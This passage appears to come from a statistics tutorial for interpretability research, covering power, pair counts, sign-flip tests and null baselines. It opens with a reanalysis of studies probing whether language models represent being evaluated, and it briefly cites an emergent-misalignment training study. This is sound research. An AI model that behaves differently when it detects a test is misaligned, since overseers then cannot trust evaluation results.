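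Two studies had used scores of this kind to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that the score rises with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found that it falls with size across 11 models.

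Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, then paired each test framing with each ordinary-use framing around identical task texts. For each of the 36 pairs, he built a direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and scored it on the same 400 texts. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. One test framing, about human supervisors watching the model, gave a correlation of +0.94 when paired with a framing about an agent midway through a live job and −0.82 when paired with one about a private everyday chat.

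Correlations across only four models are unstable. Noël calculates that under pure noise, there would be an 83% chance of every test framing producing both positive and negative trends. He therefore recomputed the trends on separate halves of the 400 texts. Combinations that gave a rising trend on one half tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of 0.874 after adjusting for the smaller number of texts. This rules out the choice of scoring texts as the main cause of the mixed signs. But both halves used the same four models, so the result doesn't show that a framing would produce the same trend in four other models.

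The directions themselves are clearer evidence, and Noël measured them in ten models from four families. Directions built from the same combination of framings but different halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different combinations had a similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task text was enough to recover a combination's direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9925.

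This happens because the task text is the same on both sides, so subtraction removes nearly all of it and leaves the difference between the framings. In design-effect terms, the correlation within a framing is close to 1, so hundreds of task texts in one framing provide little more information than one observation. This depends on how the researcher builds the pairs. In Manek's pairs, which vary in surface form, a single item had a similarity of only 0.138 to the full direction, so additional items added information.

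### How much of the score belongs to the model

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests, gives a way to calculate how many framings a study needs. It divides the variance in a set of scores among the things that could have been different, such as the examiner, the questions or the day. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the method with simulated data in which language models grade 120 short texts. Repeated runs with one prompt and one model agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. But the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in the ranking that would carry over to other acceptable prompts and models, was only 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

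In Noël's case the scores are supposed to describe models. The model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Much of the rest came from framings that ranked the models differently. Noël gives the coefficient for *k* combinations of framings and *n* blocks of scoring texts as

E*ρ*² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘ𝓌/*k* + σ²ₘᵢ/*n* + σ²ᵣ/(*kn*)),

where σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘ𝓌 reflects how far the ranking of models changes with the framings, σ²ₘᵢ how far it changes with the texts, and σ²ᵣ is what remains. For one combination and one block, the coefficient was 0.018. An unlimited number of texts would raise it to 0.021, and an unlimited number of framings to 0.541.

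By convention, 0.80 is good enough for ranking. If the terms that involve texts are small, the formula reaches 0.80 when *k* is four times σ²ₘ𝓌/σ²ₘ, so the required *k* depends heavily on how much the models really differ. Noël's estimate of about nine combinations assumes that the real differences are as large as those in the published scores. With the much smaller differences he measured, no number of framings is enough. A separate calculation, which treats the two sides of the contrast as distinct, puts the requirement at 56 test framings. Nine is therefore the optimistic figure, although the variances measured for another model family, OLMo-2, gave a similar estimate of ten.

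The 36 combinations contain only 12 framings, so they are not 36 independent observations. Analyzing them as unrelated prompts would have raised the coefficient for the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to drop blank tokens. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than the framings or any other source. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) similarly divides the variance in the preferences that models express, to find out how much a model's ranking of outcomes changes with the method of asking.

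All these percentages are rough. Noël's main design has only four models, all from one family, and he wrote the framings to be varied, which affects how much variance they produce. He repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlation with size was again sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the framings again mattered more than the model. The model's share was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, so the 0.8% figure doesn't carry over to other families. Such numbers can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used five models to estimate a generalizability coefficient for safety benchmarks and got 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

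### What remains of the published results

Noël also checked how high a meaningless direction would score. He took Manek's released pairs and swapped the two sides of randomly chosen pairs before averaging, so that the direction no longer represented the contrast between the sides. A later section compares this null baseline with others. Across four models and two prompt formats, the shuffled directions reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores. Three of the four models scored clearly above the shuffled baseline in one format, but none did in both, and Manek's released code doesn't record which format produced the published scores.

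Meaningless directions can score this well partly because the score is the best of many layers, and partly because the two groups of scoring texts look so different. The "test" texts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the others are real requests from users. A classifier given only which words each text contained separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" and "would" predicted a test text, while "write" and "message" predicted a user request. Any direction that responds to multiple-choice format will score well on these texts.

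Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model and different texts. When user requests were rewritten in exam format, a probe trained on exam questions and ordinary chats labelled 94.5% of them as tests. The figure fell to 7.2% when the training set included both formats for both tests and ordinary chats. But part of this improvement may be because the training and test sets were not independent. The exam-style requests were rewritten versions of the ordinary ones, and Devbunova describes a standard random split. Unless each request was kept in the same set as its rewritten version, the content of many test-set prompts also appeared in the training set.

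Chaudhary and colleagues' scaling result changed little under the one correction Noël could apply. He estimated how much of each score comes from picking the best of many layers and subtracted it, which lowered the correlation with model size from +0.600 to +0.561. He could not test their 15 models with the shuffled-direction check, which had cast doubt on Manek's scores. Still, a correlation across 15 models is much less likely to arise by chance than one across four. Noël also notes that both published correlations lie inside the range he found with his 36 combinations, but this is weak evidence that framing explains the disagreement, since that range covers nearly every possible correlation.

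Manek also reported that the layer with the highest score shifts with model size. When Noël resampled the scoring texts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%, because many layers scored almost equally well. The best layer may still shift with model size, but these data can't show that it does.

Noël concludes only that the score is mainly a property of the prompt. Models may still represent being tested.

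### When the model gives the same answer every time

An activation study needs statistics to support claims beyond the particular pairs it tests, because a different choice of texts could give different results. This uncertainty remains even though a model's activations for a given text never vary. Claims about only the tested pairs have no random error and need no statistics.

This applies even if the researcher didn't pick the texts at random. Westfall and colleagues call stimuli random if others could have served the purpose just as well, however carefully the experimenter chose them. The exception is a study that uses every stimulus it draws conclusions about, such as all ten single-digit numbers. A study of urgent requests can't do this, because nobody can list them all. Kishore makes the related point that settings that reduce randomness in a model's output make repeated runs agree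 but don't affect the differences between prompts. Noël's scores were deterministic, and the trend with model size still reversed when he changed the framing.

What counts as one observation therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to count |
|---|---|
| Feature 9,041 is higher with "right now" than with "at some point" | Different requests that contain these phrases |
| Feature 9,041 is higher in urgent requests | Separately written ways of expressing urgency |
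| Language models generally have an urgency feature | Models, preferably from different families |
| Larger models represent urgency more strongly | Models of different sizes, each measured with several framings |

If all 12 pairs in the urgency study contrast "right now" with "at some point", the researcher has 12 observations of those two phrases but only one of urgency, and can't tell how much the result depends on the phrases because they never change. Twelve pairs that each express urgency differently take no more compute to run and come much closer to 12 observations of urgency.

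## How many pairs one planned comparison needs

Whether 12 differently worded urgency pairs will be enough depends on how large the effect is compared with its variation from pair to pair. For simplicity, the calculation here assumes that the researcher chooses a single feature in advance, for example by testing feature 9,041 again on new pairs. Searching all 16,384 features requires much stricter cut-offs, and pairs that share a template provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs.

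### Two effect sizes for the same difference

Feature 9,041 had a paired effect size of 1.17, which is its mean difference (0.60) divided by the standard deviation of the differences (0.51). Many researchers are more familiar with the pooled Cohen's *d*, which divides the same mean difference by the standard deviation of the feature's values within each condition. Suppose feature 9,041 is high in sentences about contracts and low in sentences about concerts, so its values have a standard deviation of 1.2 among the urgent sentences and 1.2 among the calm ones. The pooled *d* is then 0.60/1.2, or 0.5.

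The two numbers differ because subtracting within pairs removes the variation between contracts and concerts. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula for the standard deviation of the differences. When both sides vary equally, it leads to

paired effect size = pooled *d* / √(2(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the correlation between the two sides across pairs. In the example *r* is about 0.91, so the paired effect size is more than twice the pooled one. At a correlation of 0.5 they are equal, and below that the paired effect size is the smaller of the two.

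The power of a paired test depends on the paired effect size, so that is the number to enter in power software. A researcher who entered 0.5 for feature 9,041 would plan for 34 pairs, although eight would be enough if the true value were 1.17. Without pairing, the same power would require 64 urgent sentences and 64 unrelated calm ones. If a published study reports only the *t* statistic of a paired test and the number of pairs *n*, the paired effect size is *t*/√*n*. This value partly depends on how closely the study matched its pairs, so it may not apply to more loosely matched pairs.

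### From effect size to number of pairs

The mean of *n* differences has a standard error of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences. If the true paired effect size is *d*, the mean will on average lie *d*√*n* standard errors from zero. At the 0.05 cut-off, a result is significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In a normal distribution, 80% of results lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. For 80% power, the centre must therefore be 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off:

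*d*√*n* = 1.96 + 0.84, so *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² = 7.84/*d*².

The formula treats σ as known. A *t*-test estimates it from the same pairs, which takes about two more.

| Paired effect size | 7.84/*d*² | Pairs needed with a *t*-test | Power with 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 87.1 | 90 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31.4 | 34 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 12.3 | 15 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 7.8 | 10 | 88% |

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of pairs needed. With 12 pairs, a planned comparison has 80% power only for paired effect sizes of about 0.89 or more.

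The usual target of 80% power is a convention. Lakens traces it to the judgment that a false positive is four times as serious as a missed effect, which sets a 20% chance of a miss against a 5% chance of a false positive. Where extra pairs are easy to add, a researcher can aim higher. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of whether models' explanations mention the cues that influenced their answers, set a target of 90% for its test of the models' internals. It reports that the usable items for one model, Qwen3-8B, gave only 86%.

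Detecting an interaction takes more data. In the crossed items with and without "now", the urgency effect is the average of two differences, and the interaction is one difference minus the other. If these differences vary independently, the interaction has twice the standard deviation of the urgency effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many items.

### Planning from a pilot

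A pilot, a small trial run before the main experiment, can provide an estimate of *d*, but the estimate may be too imprecise to set the number of pairs. The researcher's pilot estimate for feature 9,041 is 1.17, for which the formula gives six pairs. Even if the researcher had chosen the feature beforehand, the 95% confidence interval for its paired effect size would run from about 0.4 to 1.9, and at 0.4 the main experiment would need about 50 pairs. The estimate is also probably too high, because the researcher picked the feature for its large difference.

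Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, considers pilot studies "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes. His example is the many studies comparing the vocabularies of old and young adults. Overall, old adults know more words, but studies with about 20 people found effect sizes from −1.5 to 2.5.

Errors in a pilot's estimate have a large effect on the plan because the formula squares *d*. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *On the data requirements of probing*. Their method uses the difference in accuracy between two probes in a pilot to recommend an amount of training data. They tried it on probes that told past tense from present, comparing BERT with GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. One pilot found a difference of 3.6 percentage points, which led to a recommendation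 of about 300,000 training examples. Another, with four times as much data, found a difference of 0.9 points, which led to a recommendation of 4.6 million. In their own experiments, about 16,000 training examples and 4,096 test examples were enough.

Brysbaert recommends starting from the smallest effect that would matter. For psychology he suggests an effect size of 0.4, which requires 52 participants in a simple comparison of two conditions. No such convention exists for SAE features, but the researcher can set a threshold in the feature's own units. For instance, if rewording a request without changing its urgency moves feature 9,041 by 0.3, an urgency effect smaller than 0.3 would hardly justify calling it an "urgency feature".

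The pilot can then supply the standard deviation. A cautious researcher can use the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the estimate. With 12 pairs and an estimate of 0.51, the one-sided 80% upper limit is 0.64. The planned effect size is then 0.3/0.64, or 0.47, which requires 38 pairs. Using 0.51 would give 25 pairs.

When the formula's assumptions are doubtful, simulation is safer. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) describe a procedure in which the researcher assumes an effect, generates thousands of artificial datasets that contain it, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the result is significant in the right direction. They recommend repeating this for a range of assumed effects, and they warn against calculating power after the experiment from the observed effect. Power calculated that way only restates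 the p-value, so it is always high for a significant result and low for a clearly non-significant one.

### The sign-flip test

With few pairs, the sign-flip test is a good alternative to the *t*-test because it doesn't require normally distributed differences. The p-value of 0.003 for feature 9,041 came from this test, which works like this:

1. Calculate the observed mean difference, 0.60.
2. Reverse the sign of some of the differences, as if the urgent and calm sentences in those pairs had changed places, and calculate the mean again.
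3. Do this for all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of signs.
4. Count the combinations whose mean is at least 0.60 from zero in either direction, including the original one, and divide by 4,096.

The count here is 12, which can be checked by hand. Ignoring their signs, the differences add up to 7.4. A mean of at least 0.60 requires a sum of at least 7.2. Making a difference negative lowers the sum by twice its size, so the negative differences can total at most 0.1. Either no difference is negative, or only the 0.1 from pair 8 is, or only the 0.1 from pair 12. In each case, the zero in pair 5 can take either sign, which makes six combinations. Reversing every sign gives six more, with a mean of −0.60 or below.

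Even in the strongest possible result, where all n differences have the same sign, reversing every sign gives a mean just as far from zero. The two-sided p-value can therefore never be smaller than 2/2ⁿ, as Majhi (2026) notes in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*.

| Pairs | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 0.0005 |

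Five pairs can never reach 0.05, however large and consistent the differences are.

Pairs with a difference of exactly zero don't count towards *n*, because reversing their signs changes nothing. This matters for SAE features, which are zero most of the time. Suppose a feature rises by 1 in half of all urgency pairs and is zero for both members of the other pairs. Its paired effect size is 1.0, so the formula gives eight pairs. But the test needs at least six pairs with a nonzero difference, and a sample of eight contains that many only 14% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take 15 pairs.

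With more than about 20 pairs, there are too many combinations to list easily, so researchers draw some at random. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which compares ways of giving feedback on computer code, lists every combination for up to 20 tasks and draws 100,000 for 36. The number of draws then limits how small the p-value can be. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, drew 10,000 and describes a p-value of 0.0001 as the limit of the test's resolution, not an estimate. The test compared how strongly the first training step on insecure code pushes a model towards misaligned answers when the code is, or isn't, presented as teaching material. The push was stronger without the educational framing for 69% of 75 groups of prompts. Despite the small p-value, the difference was only about 7%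 of the push that both kinds of training produced.

The test relies on exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, swapping the two sentences of a pair must produce an equally likely result. Assigning treatments by coin toss guarantees this in a randomized experiment. A researcher can't randomly assign urgency to finished sentences, so the researcher has to assume exchangeability. If the urgent sentences are always shorter, the two sides aren't exchangeable even for a feature that doesn't respond to urgency, and a small p-value may reflect only the difference in length.

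A zero mean doesn't guarantee exchangeability either. Consider a feature that falls by 0.1 in nine out of ten urgent sentences and rises by 0.9 in the tenth. Its true mean difference is zero, but 28% of samples of 12 pairs would contain no rises, and the test would then return its smallest p-value, 0.0005. That result would correctly indicate that urgency affects the feature, but a researcher who concluded that urgency lowers it on average would be wrong. Plotting the 12 differences is a simple precaution, although it can't reveal a rare large rise that isn't in the sample.

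A valid test can also mislead when the measure depends on the scale of the activations. Majhi measured how much the classes overlap inside image classifiers and tested whether the overlap changed from one stage of training to the next. In 12,375 paired tests, 5,633 changes were significant, but every significant change in the first pass through the training data went in the wrong direction. His measure was in units of length, and the activations were spreading out as training began. After he removed the effect of scale, 2,707 changes were significant, and 2,026 of them were decreases in overlap. A comparison of activation differences between two layers or two models could go wrong in the same way if one has larger activations throughout.

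### What low power does to significant results

Low power makes real effects easy to miss and distorts the results that reach significance. With 12 pairs, a *t*-test is significant only if the observed paired effect size is at least 0.64. If the true value is 0.5, every significant result is therefore an overestimate, averaging about 0.9. If the true value is only 0.1, about one significant result in five will have the wrong sign.

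In 2014, Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called these errors Type M, for magnitude, and Type S, for sign. *How to embrace variation and accept uncertainty* (Vasishth and Gelman, 2021) gives an example from reading research. Suppose a change of wording speeds up reading by 20 milliseconds, and the differences have a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds. An experiment with 25 people has about 10% power, and its result must reach about 60 milliseconds, three times the true effect, to be significant. For 80% power, it would need 443 people, close to the 441 that 7.84/*d*² gives.

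The exaggeration also affects later studies. A follow-up planned around an effect of 60 milliseconds will be far too small and will probably fail to detect the true effect. Vasishth and Gelman add that researchers often misread such failures as evidence of no effect.

Research on language models has had the same problem. In 2020, Card and colleagues examined popular benchmarks, including MRPC, which tests whether a model can recognize that two sentences have the same meaning. MRPC has 1,725 test items, so a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 percentage points for the comparison to have 80% power. The published improvements they collected averaged 0.6 points. They predicted adequate power for only 46% of all the improvements in their sample. The same arithmetic applies to a comparison between two probes on a small test set, even though the benchmarks are old.

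### When the p-value is near 0.02

Well-powered studies of real effects don't often produce p-values between 0.01 and the usual cut-off of 0.05. Brysbaert calculates that a study with 80% power has a 60% chance of a p-value below 0.01, including a 32% chance of one below 0.001. That leaves a 20% chance of a value between 0.01 and 0.05. A series of results in that range suggests that the studies had low power or that someone selected the results.

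In psychology replication attempts, 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05. Among papers with many tests, the chance of replication was 33% if more than a third of the significant p-values were above 0.01, and 62% otherwise. These rates partly reflect selective publishing, which hardly affects a planned test that will be reported whatever the outcome. Activation studies may therefore have different rates, but there is little reason to expect a p-value of 0.02 to be strong evidence there either.

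The sensible response to a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 is to collect more pairs and see whether it falls below 0.001. An interpretability researcher can do this by writing another 30 sentence pairs and running the model for a few seconds, whereas psychologists may need months to recruit more participants.

Adding pairs only when a result isn't significant raises the false-positive rate. If the researcher tests at 0.05 and, after a nonsignificant result, doubles the sample and tests again, the overall rate is about 8%. The cleanest solution is to treat the original pairs as a pilot and run the planned test on the new ones alone. The sign-flip test needs at least 11 new pairs to reach a p-value below 0.001.

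### Estimating a direction takes more pairs

A difference-in-means direction needs a separate calculation, because the researcher is estimating thousands of numbers instead of testing one. Let *μ* be the average activation difference that an unlimited number of pairs would give. Each pair's difference is *μ* plus a deviation of its own. Let *V* be the total variance of these deviations, added up over all the coordinates of the activation. The average of *n* independent pairs is *d* = *μ* + *ē*, where *ē* is the average deviation, and its squared length is

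‖*d*‖² = ‖*μ*‖² + 2*μ*·*ē* + ‖*ē*‖².

The middle term is zero on average, and the last term averages *V*/*n*. The expected squared length of the mean difference is therefore ‖*μ*‖² + *V*/*n*, where ‖*μ*‖² is the signal, *V* is the total variance and *n* is the number of pairs.

If the variance is spread over many coordinates, *ē* is nearly at right angles to *μ*. The cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

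‖*μ*‖ / √(‖*μ*‖² + *V*/*n*).

Suppose the total variance is 20 times the squared signal. With 10 pairs, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 20/10) ≈ 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. With 100 pairs, it is 1/√(1 + 20/100) ≈ 0.91.

Showing that two groups of texts differ along a known direction takes far fewer pairs than estimating that direction accurately. If 5% of the total variance in this example lies along *μ*, the paired effect size in that direction is 1.0, and ten pairs give 80% power. But a direction estimated from the same ten pairs is more than 45° from the true one.

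Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how many pairs such directions need to become stable. He used the 13th layer of Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, he calculated a reference direction from 500 pairs and compared it with directions from smaller random subsets, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

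Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs that produced the reference, so each subset's direction shares part of its error with the reference direction. The formula can be adjusted for this. The figures below again assume a total variance of 20 times the squared signal.

| Pairs | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine with a 500-pair reference that includes them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
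| 50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 150 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The overlap makes little difference for small subsets. A cosine of 0.95 with 150 pairs implies a variance about 24 times the squared signal, so the assumed ratio of 20 is realistic for Braun's data. However, directions in his datasets took more pairs to stabilise when the behaviour was harder to steer, because the individual pair differences were less aligned.

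The formula also explains an observation in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025). As that study used more examples, the difference vector between the two sides became shorter, but steering with it worked better. In small samples, much of the vector's length is noise. At the ratio of 20, the average difference vector is about 1.7 times as long as the true one with 10 pairs and 1.1 times as long with 100. A long difference vector from a few pairs is therefore not evidence of a strong effect.

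### Checking a direction by splitting the pairs

A researcher who doesn't know *V* can split the pairs in half and calculate a direction from each half. If the cosine between these two directions is *c*, the direction calculated from all the pairs has a cosine of about √(2*c*/(1 + *c*)) with the true direction.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, used this kind of split to study sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each pair contrasted a pleased message with an annoyed one on the same topic. They kept all pairs on the same topic in the same half, so the halves contained 28 and 32 pairs. They then averaged the results over 100 random splits. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

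| Language | Cosine between halves, in four models | Implied cosine with the true direction, all 60 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.43 to 0.76 |

Sixty pairs were plenty for English but too few for Yoruba, so a number that works for one contrast may not work for another. Said and colleagues can't tell why the languages differ, because Yoruba words split into more tokens, the models have probably seen less Yoruba text, and different people wrote the sentences in each language.

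In the case with the lowest Yoruba agreement, 0.10, a probe still classified 62.5% of new messages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Above-chance accuracy doesn't show that a direction is stable, because many different directions can separate two groups of texts moderately well.

Some researchers instead use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the existing pairs, with repeats allowed. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares directions from 200 such samples with the direction from the full data and counts a mean cosine above 0.8 as stable. Early layers scored 0.74 to 0.80, and later ones scored higher. These cosines overstate how reliable the direction is, because the samples reuse the pairs behind the full-data direction and so share its errors. For a difference-in-means direction, pure noise would give a bootstrap cosine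 of about 0.71, and a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.66 with the true direction. The paper's directions come from probes, for which the figures may differ, but its early layers could be close to noise. Comparing directions from separate halves of the data avoids this problem, since pure noise then gives a cosine near zero.

### When more pairs do not help

Extra pairs make an estimate more precise, but they can't fix an estimate that measures the wrong thing. In one Yoruba analysis, Said and colleagues first looked for the layer where the two halves agreed best and found one with a cosine of 0.94. But the supposed sentiment direction at that layer had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long messages from short ones. More pairs with the same length imbalance would only have made this direction more stable.

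New pairs from the same source can also repeat its peculiarities. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studied directions for emotions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions in the full data came from the speakers they shared, and recording the same ten people again would not have removed it. When the data was split into halves with different speakers, the anger directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65, but the anger direction from one half also had a cosine of 0.60 with the direction for surprise. A rival concept is therefore a useful comparison, because 0.65 alone could look like good agreement between the halves.

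A planning method can recommend a very large sample when there is no real difference to find. Zhu and colleagues compared two kinds of probe on sentences in which two neighbouring words might have been swapped. They couldn't tell the probes apart even with more than 16,000 test examples, and their planning method recommended up to 7.8 million training examples. They call this recommendation meaningless because it was based on small random differences in the pilots.

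A large enough sample makes even trivial differences statistically significant. With 10,000 urgency pairs, a test would have more than 80% power to detect a paired effect size of 0.03. A feature with an effect that small would be higher on the urgent side in only about 51% of pairs.

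## Choosing a null baseline

Comparing a result with a null baseline is a stricter test than comparing it with zero. The baseline is the result the same analysis gives after the researcher deliberately removes the claimed effect. Each way of removing the effect leaves different things in place, so a finding can beat one baseline and fail against another. The table starts with the baseline that takes the least work to run.

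| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it can defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Texts, activations and features | The link between each text and its side of the contrast | The difference is larger than chance would produce |
| Sham pairs | The model, the SAE and a consistent change of wording | The change in the concept | The difference is specific to the concept |
| Control task | Activations and the frequency of each label | The link between labels and meaning | A probe is accurate because of what the activations encode |
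| Random rotation | The lengths of activations and the angles between them | Their alignment with particular neurons or features | This neuron or feature is special |
| Reinitialized network | The architecture, the texts and sometimes the token embeddings | What the network learned | The model learned to represent the concept |

### From null results to a p-value

A researcher can usually repeat a baseline many times with fresh randomness. If *B* is the number of null results, the Monte Carlo p-value is

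*p* = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (*B* + 1).

The added ones count the observed result as one of the draws. If the effect is absent, the observed result is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 results, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. Without the added ones, a result that beat every draw would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

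*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test is valid for any number of null draws, *B*, and that *B* only limits how small the p-value can get. With 20 draws the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single null result at least as large as the observed one raises the p-value to 0.095. With 100 draws the minimum is 0.0099, and the p-value stays below 0.05 with up to four such null results. A search through thousands of features may need a much stricter cut-off than 100 draws can reach.

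Some researchers instead set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the null results, which is roughly equivalent to testing at the 0.05 level. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) did this for models trained to have known quirks, such as one involving Italian food. It ran 50 generic prompts through an SAE with about 16,000 features and measured what fraction of the features related to the quirk. The noise floor was so high that little valid signal remained, and the paper left SAEs out of its main results. It used only one SAE and models with a billion parameters, so other SAEs may do better.

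### Shuffled labels and sham pairs

The researcher shuffles labels in a minimal-pair study by swapping the two sides of randomly chosen pairs, as in the sign-flip test. The activations stay the same, so the model doesn't have to run again. In the urgency study, the analysis picks the feature with the largest mean difference, so each shuffle has to repeat the search through all 16,384 features and record the largest difference. Shuffling the 24 sentences without regard to pairs would be a mistake, because differences between contracts and concerts would inflate the null results.

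A shuffled-label baseline can't reveal a confound. If every urgent sentence contains "now", the true labels correlate with "now" and the shuffled ones don't, so a detector for "now" easily beats the baseline. Because even a confounded detector can beat it, failing to beat it is more worrying, and some of the published evaluation-awareness scores did fail.

Sham pairs are harder to beat, because they contain a consistent change that has nothing to do with the concept. The contract pair from the urgency study could have this sham counterpart:

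- The contract is back on your desk; you have ten lawyers to review it.
- The contract is back on your desk; you have ten bankers to review it.

The sham change is in the same place as the change between "minutes" and "months" and involves the same number of words. The researcher should also check that the sham activation differences have about the same norm as the real ones. Changing "The" to "the" would be a poor sham for a contrast in meaning, since it produced a much smaller difference in Tuomi's example.

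Sham pairs are a harder baseline to beat than shuffled signs. For real pairs, the expected squared length of the average difference is ‖*μ*‖² + *V*/*n*, where ‖*μ*‖² is the squared signal, *V* is the total variance and *n* is the number of pairs. Shuffling randomizes the signs, so the signal tends to cancel and the expected squared length falls to (‖*μ*‖² + *V*)/*n*. With 12 pairs and a variance of 20 times the squared signal, the real value is 2.67 times the squared signal and the shuffled value is 1.75 times. The real difference is therefore only about 23% longer than a typical shuffled one. A sham contrast with the same size of signal and variance has the same expected squared length as the real contrast.

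The researcher can repeat the whole search on the sham pairs. If the best "lawyer feature" also has a mean difference of 0.60, a consistent change of wording is enough to produce a difference that large. Feature 9,041 could still be specific to urgency, so the researcher should also check whether it responds to lawyers and bankers.

Each sham contrast gives only one null result, however many pairs it contains. With five contrasts, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6 (0.17). Reaching 1/21 (0.048) takes 20 contrasts, or 240 pairs at 12 pairs each. Even then the p-value is approximate, because the researcher chooses the sham contrasts instead of drawing them at random.

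### Control tasks

A trained probe can score well by memorizing which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely. Each word keeps its tag wherever it occurs, so if "cat" gets the verb tag, it counts as a verb in every sentence. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

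| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was no better than the linear probe on the real labels, but it was much better at memorizing meaningless ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a neural network scored 92.3% with the real labels and 93.0% with meaningless ones. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting such probes, didn't reliably help.

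Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one by mapping every word in its dataset to a random tag, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the control task removes ambiguity. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has a single tag, so the best possible probe for that task just memorizes each word's tag.

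*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and two layers with different selectivity may differ only in how easily a probe can identify words from their activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort of learning the labels. The paper reports that such probes don't need tuning for selectivity.

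Memorization is worst in small studies. With 24 sentences and 2,304-dimensional activations, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any assignment of labels. Only its accuracy on held-out pairs can therefore show whether it learned anything.

### Random rotations

A random rotation multiplies every activation *x* by the same random orthogonal matrix *Q*, which describes a rotation or reflection. This preserves the length of every activation and the angle between any two.

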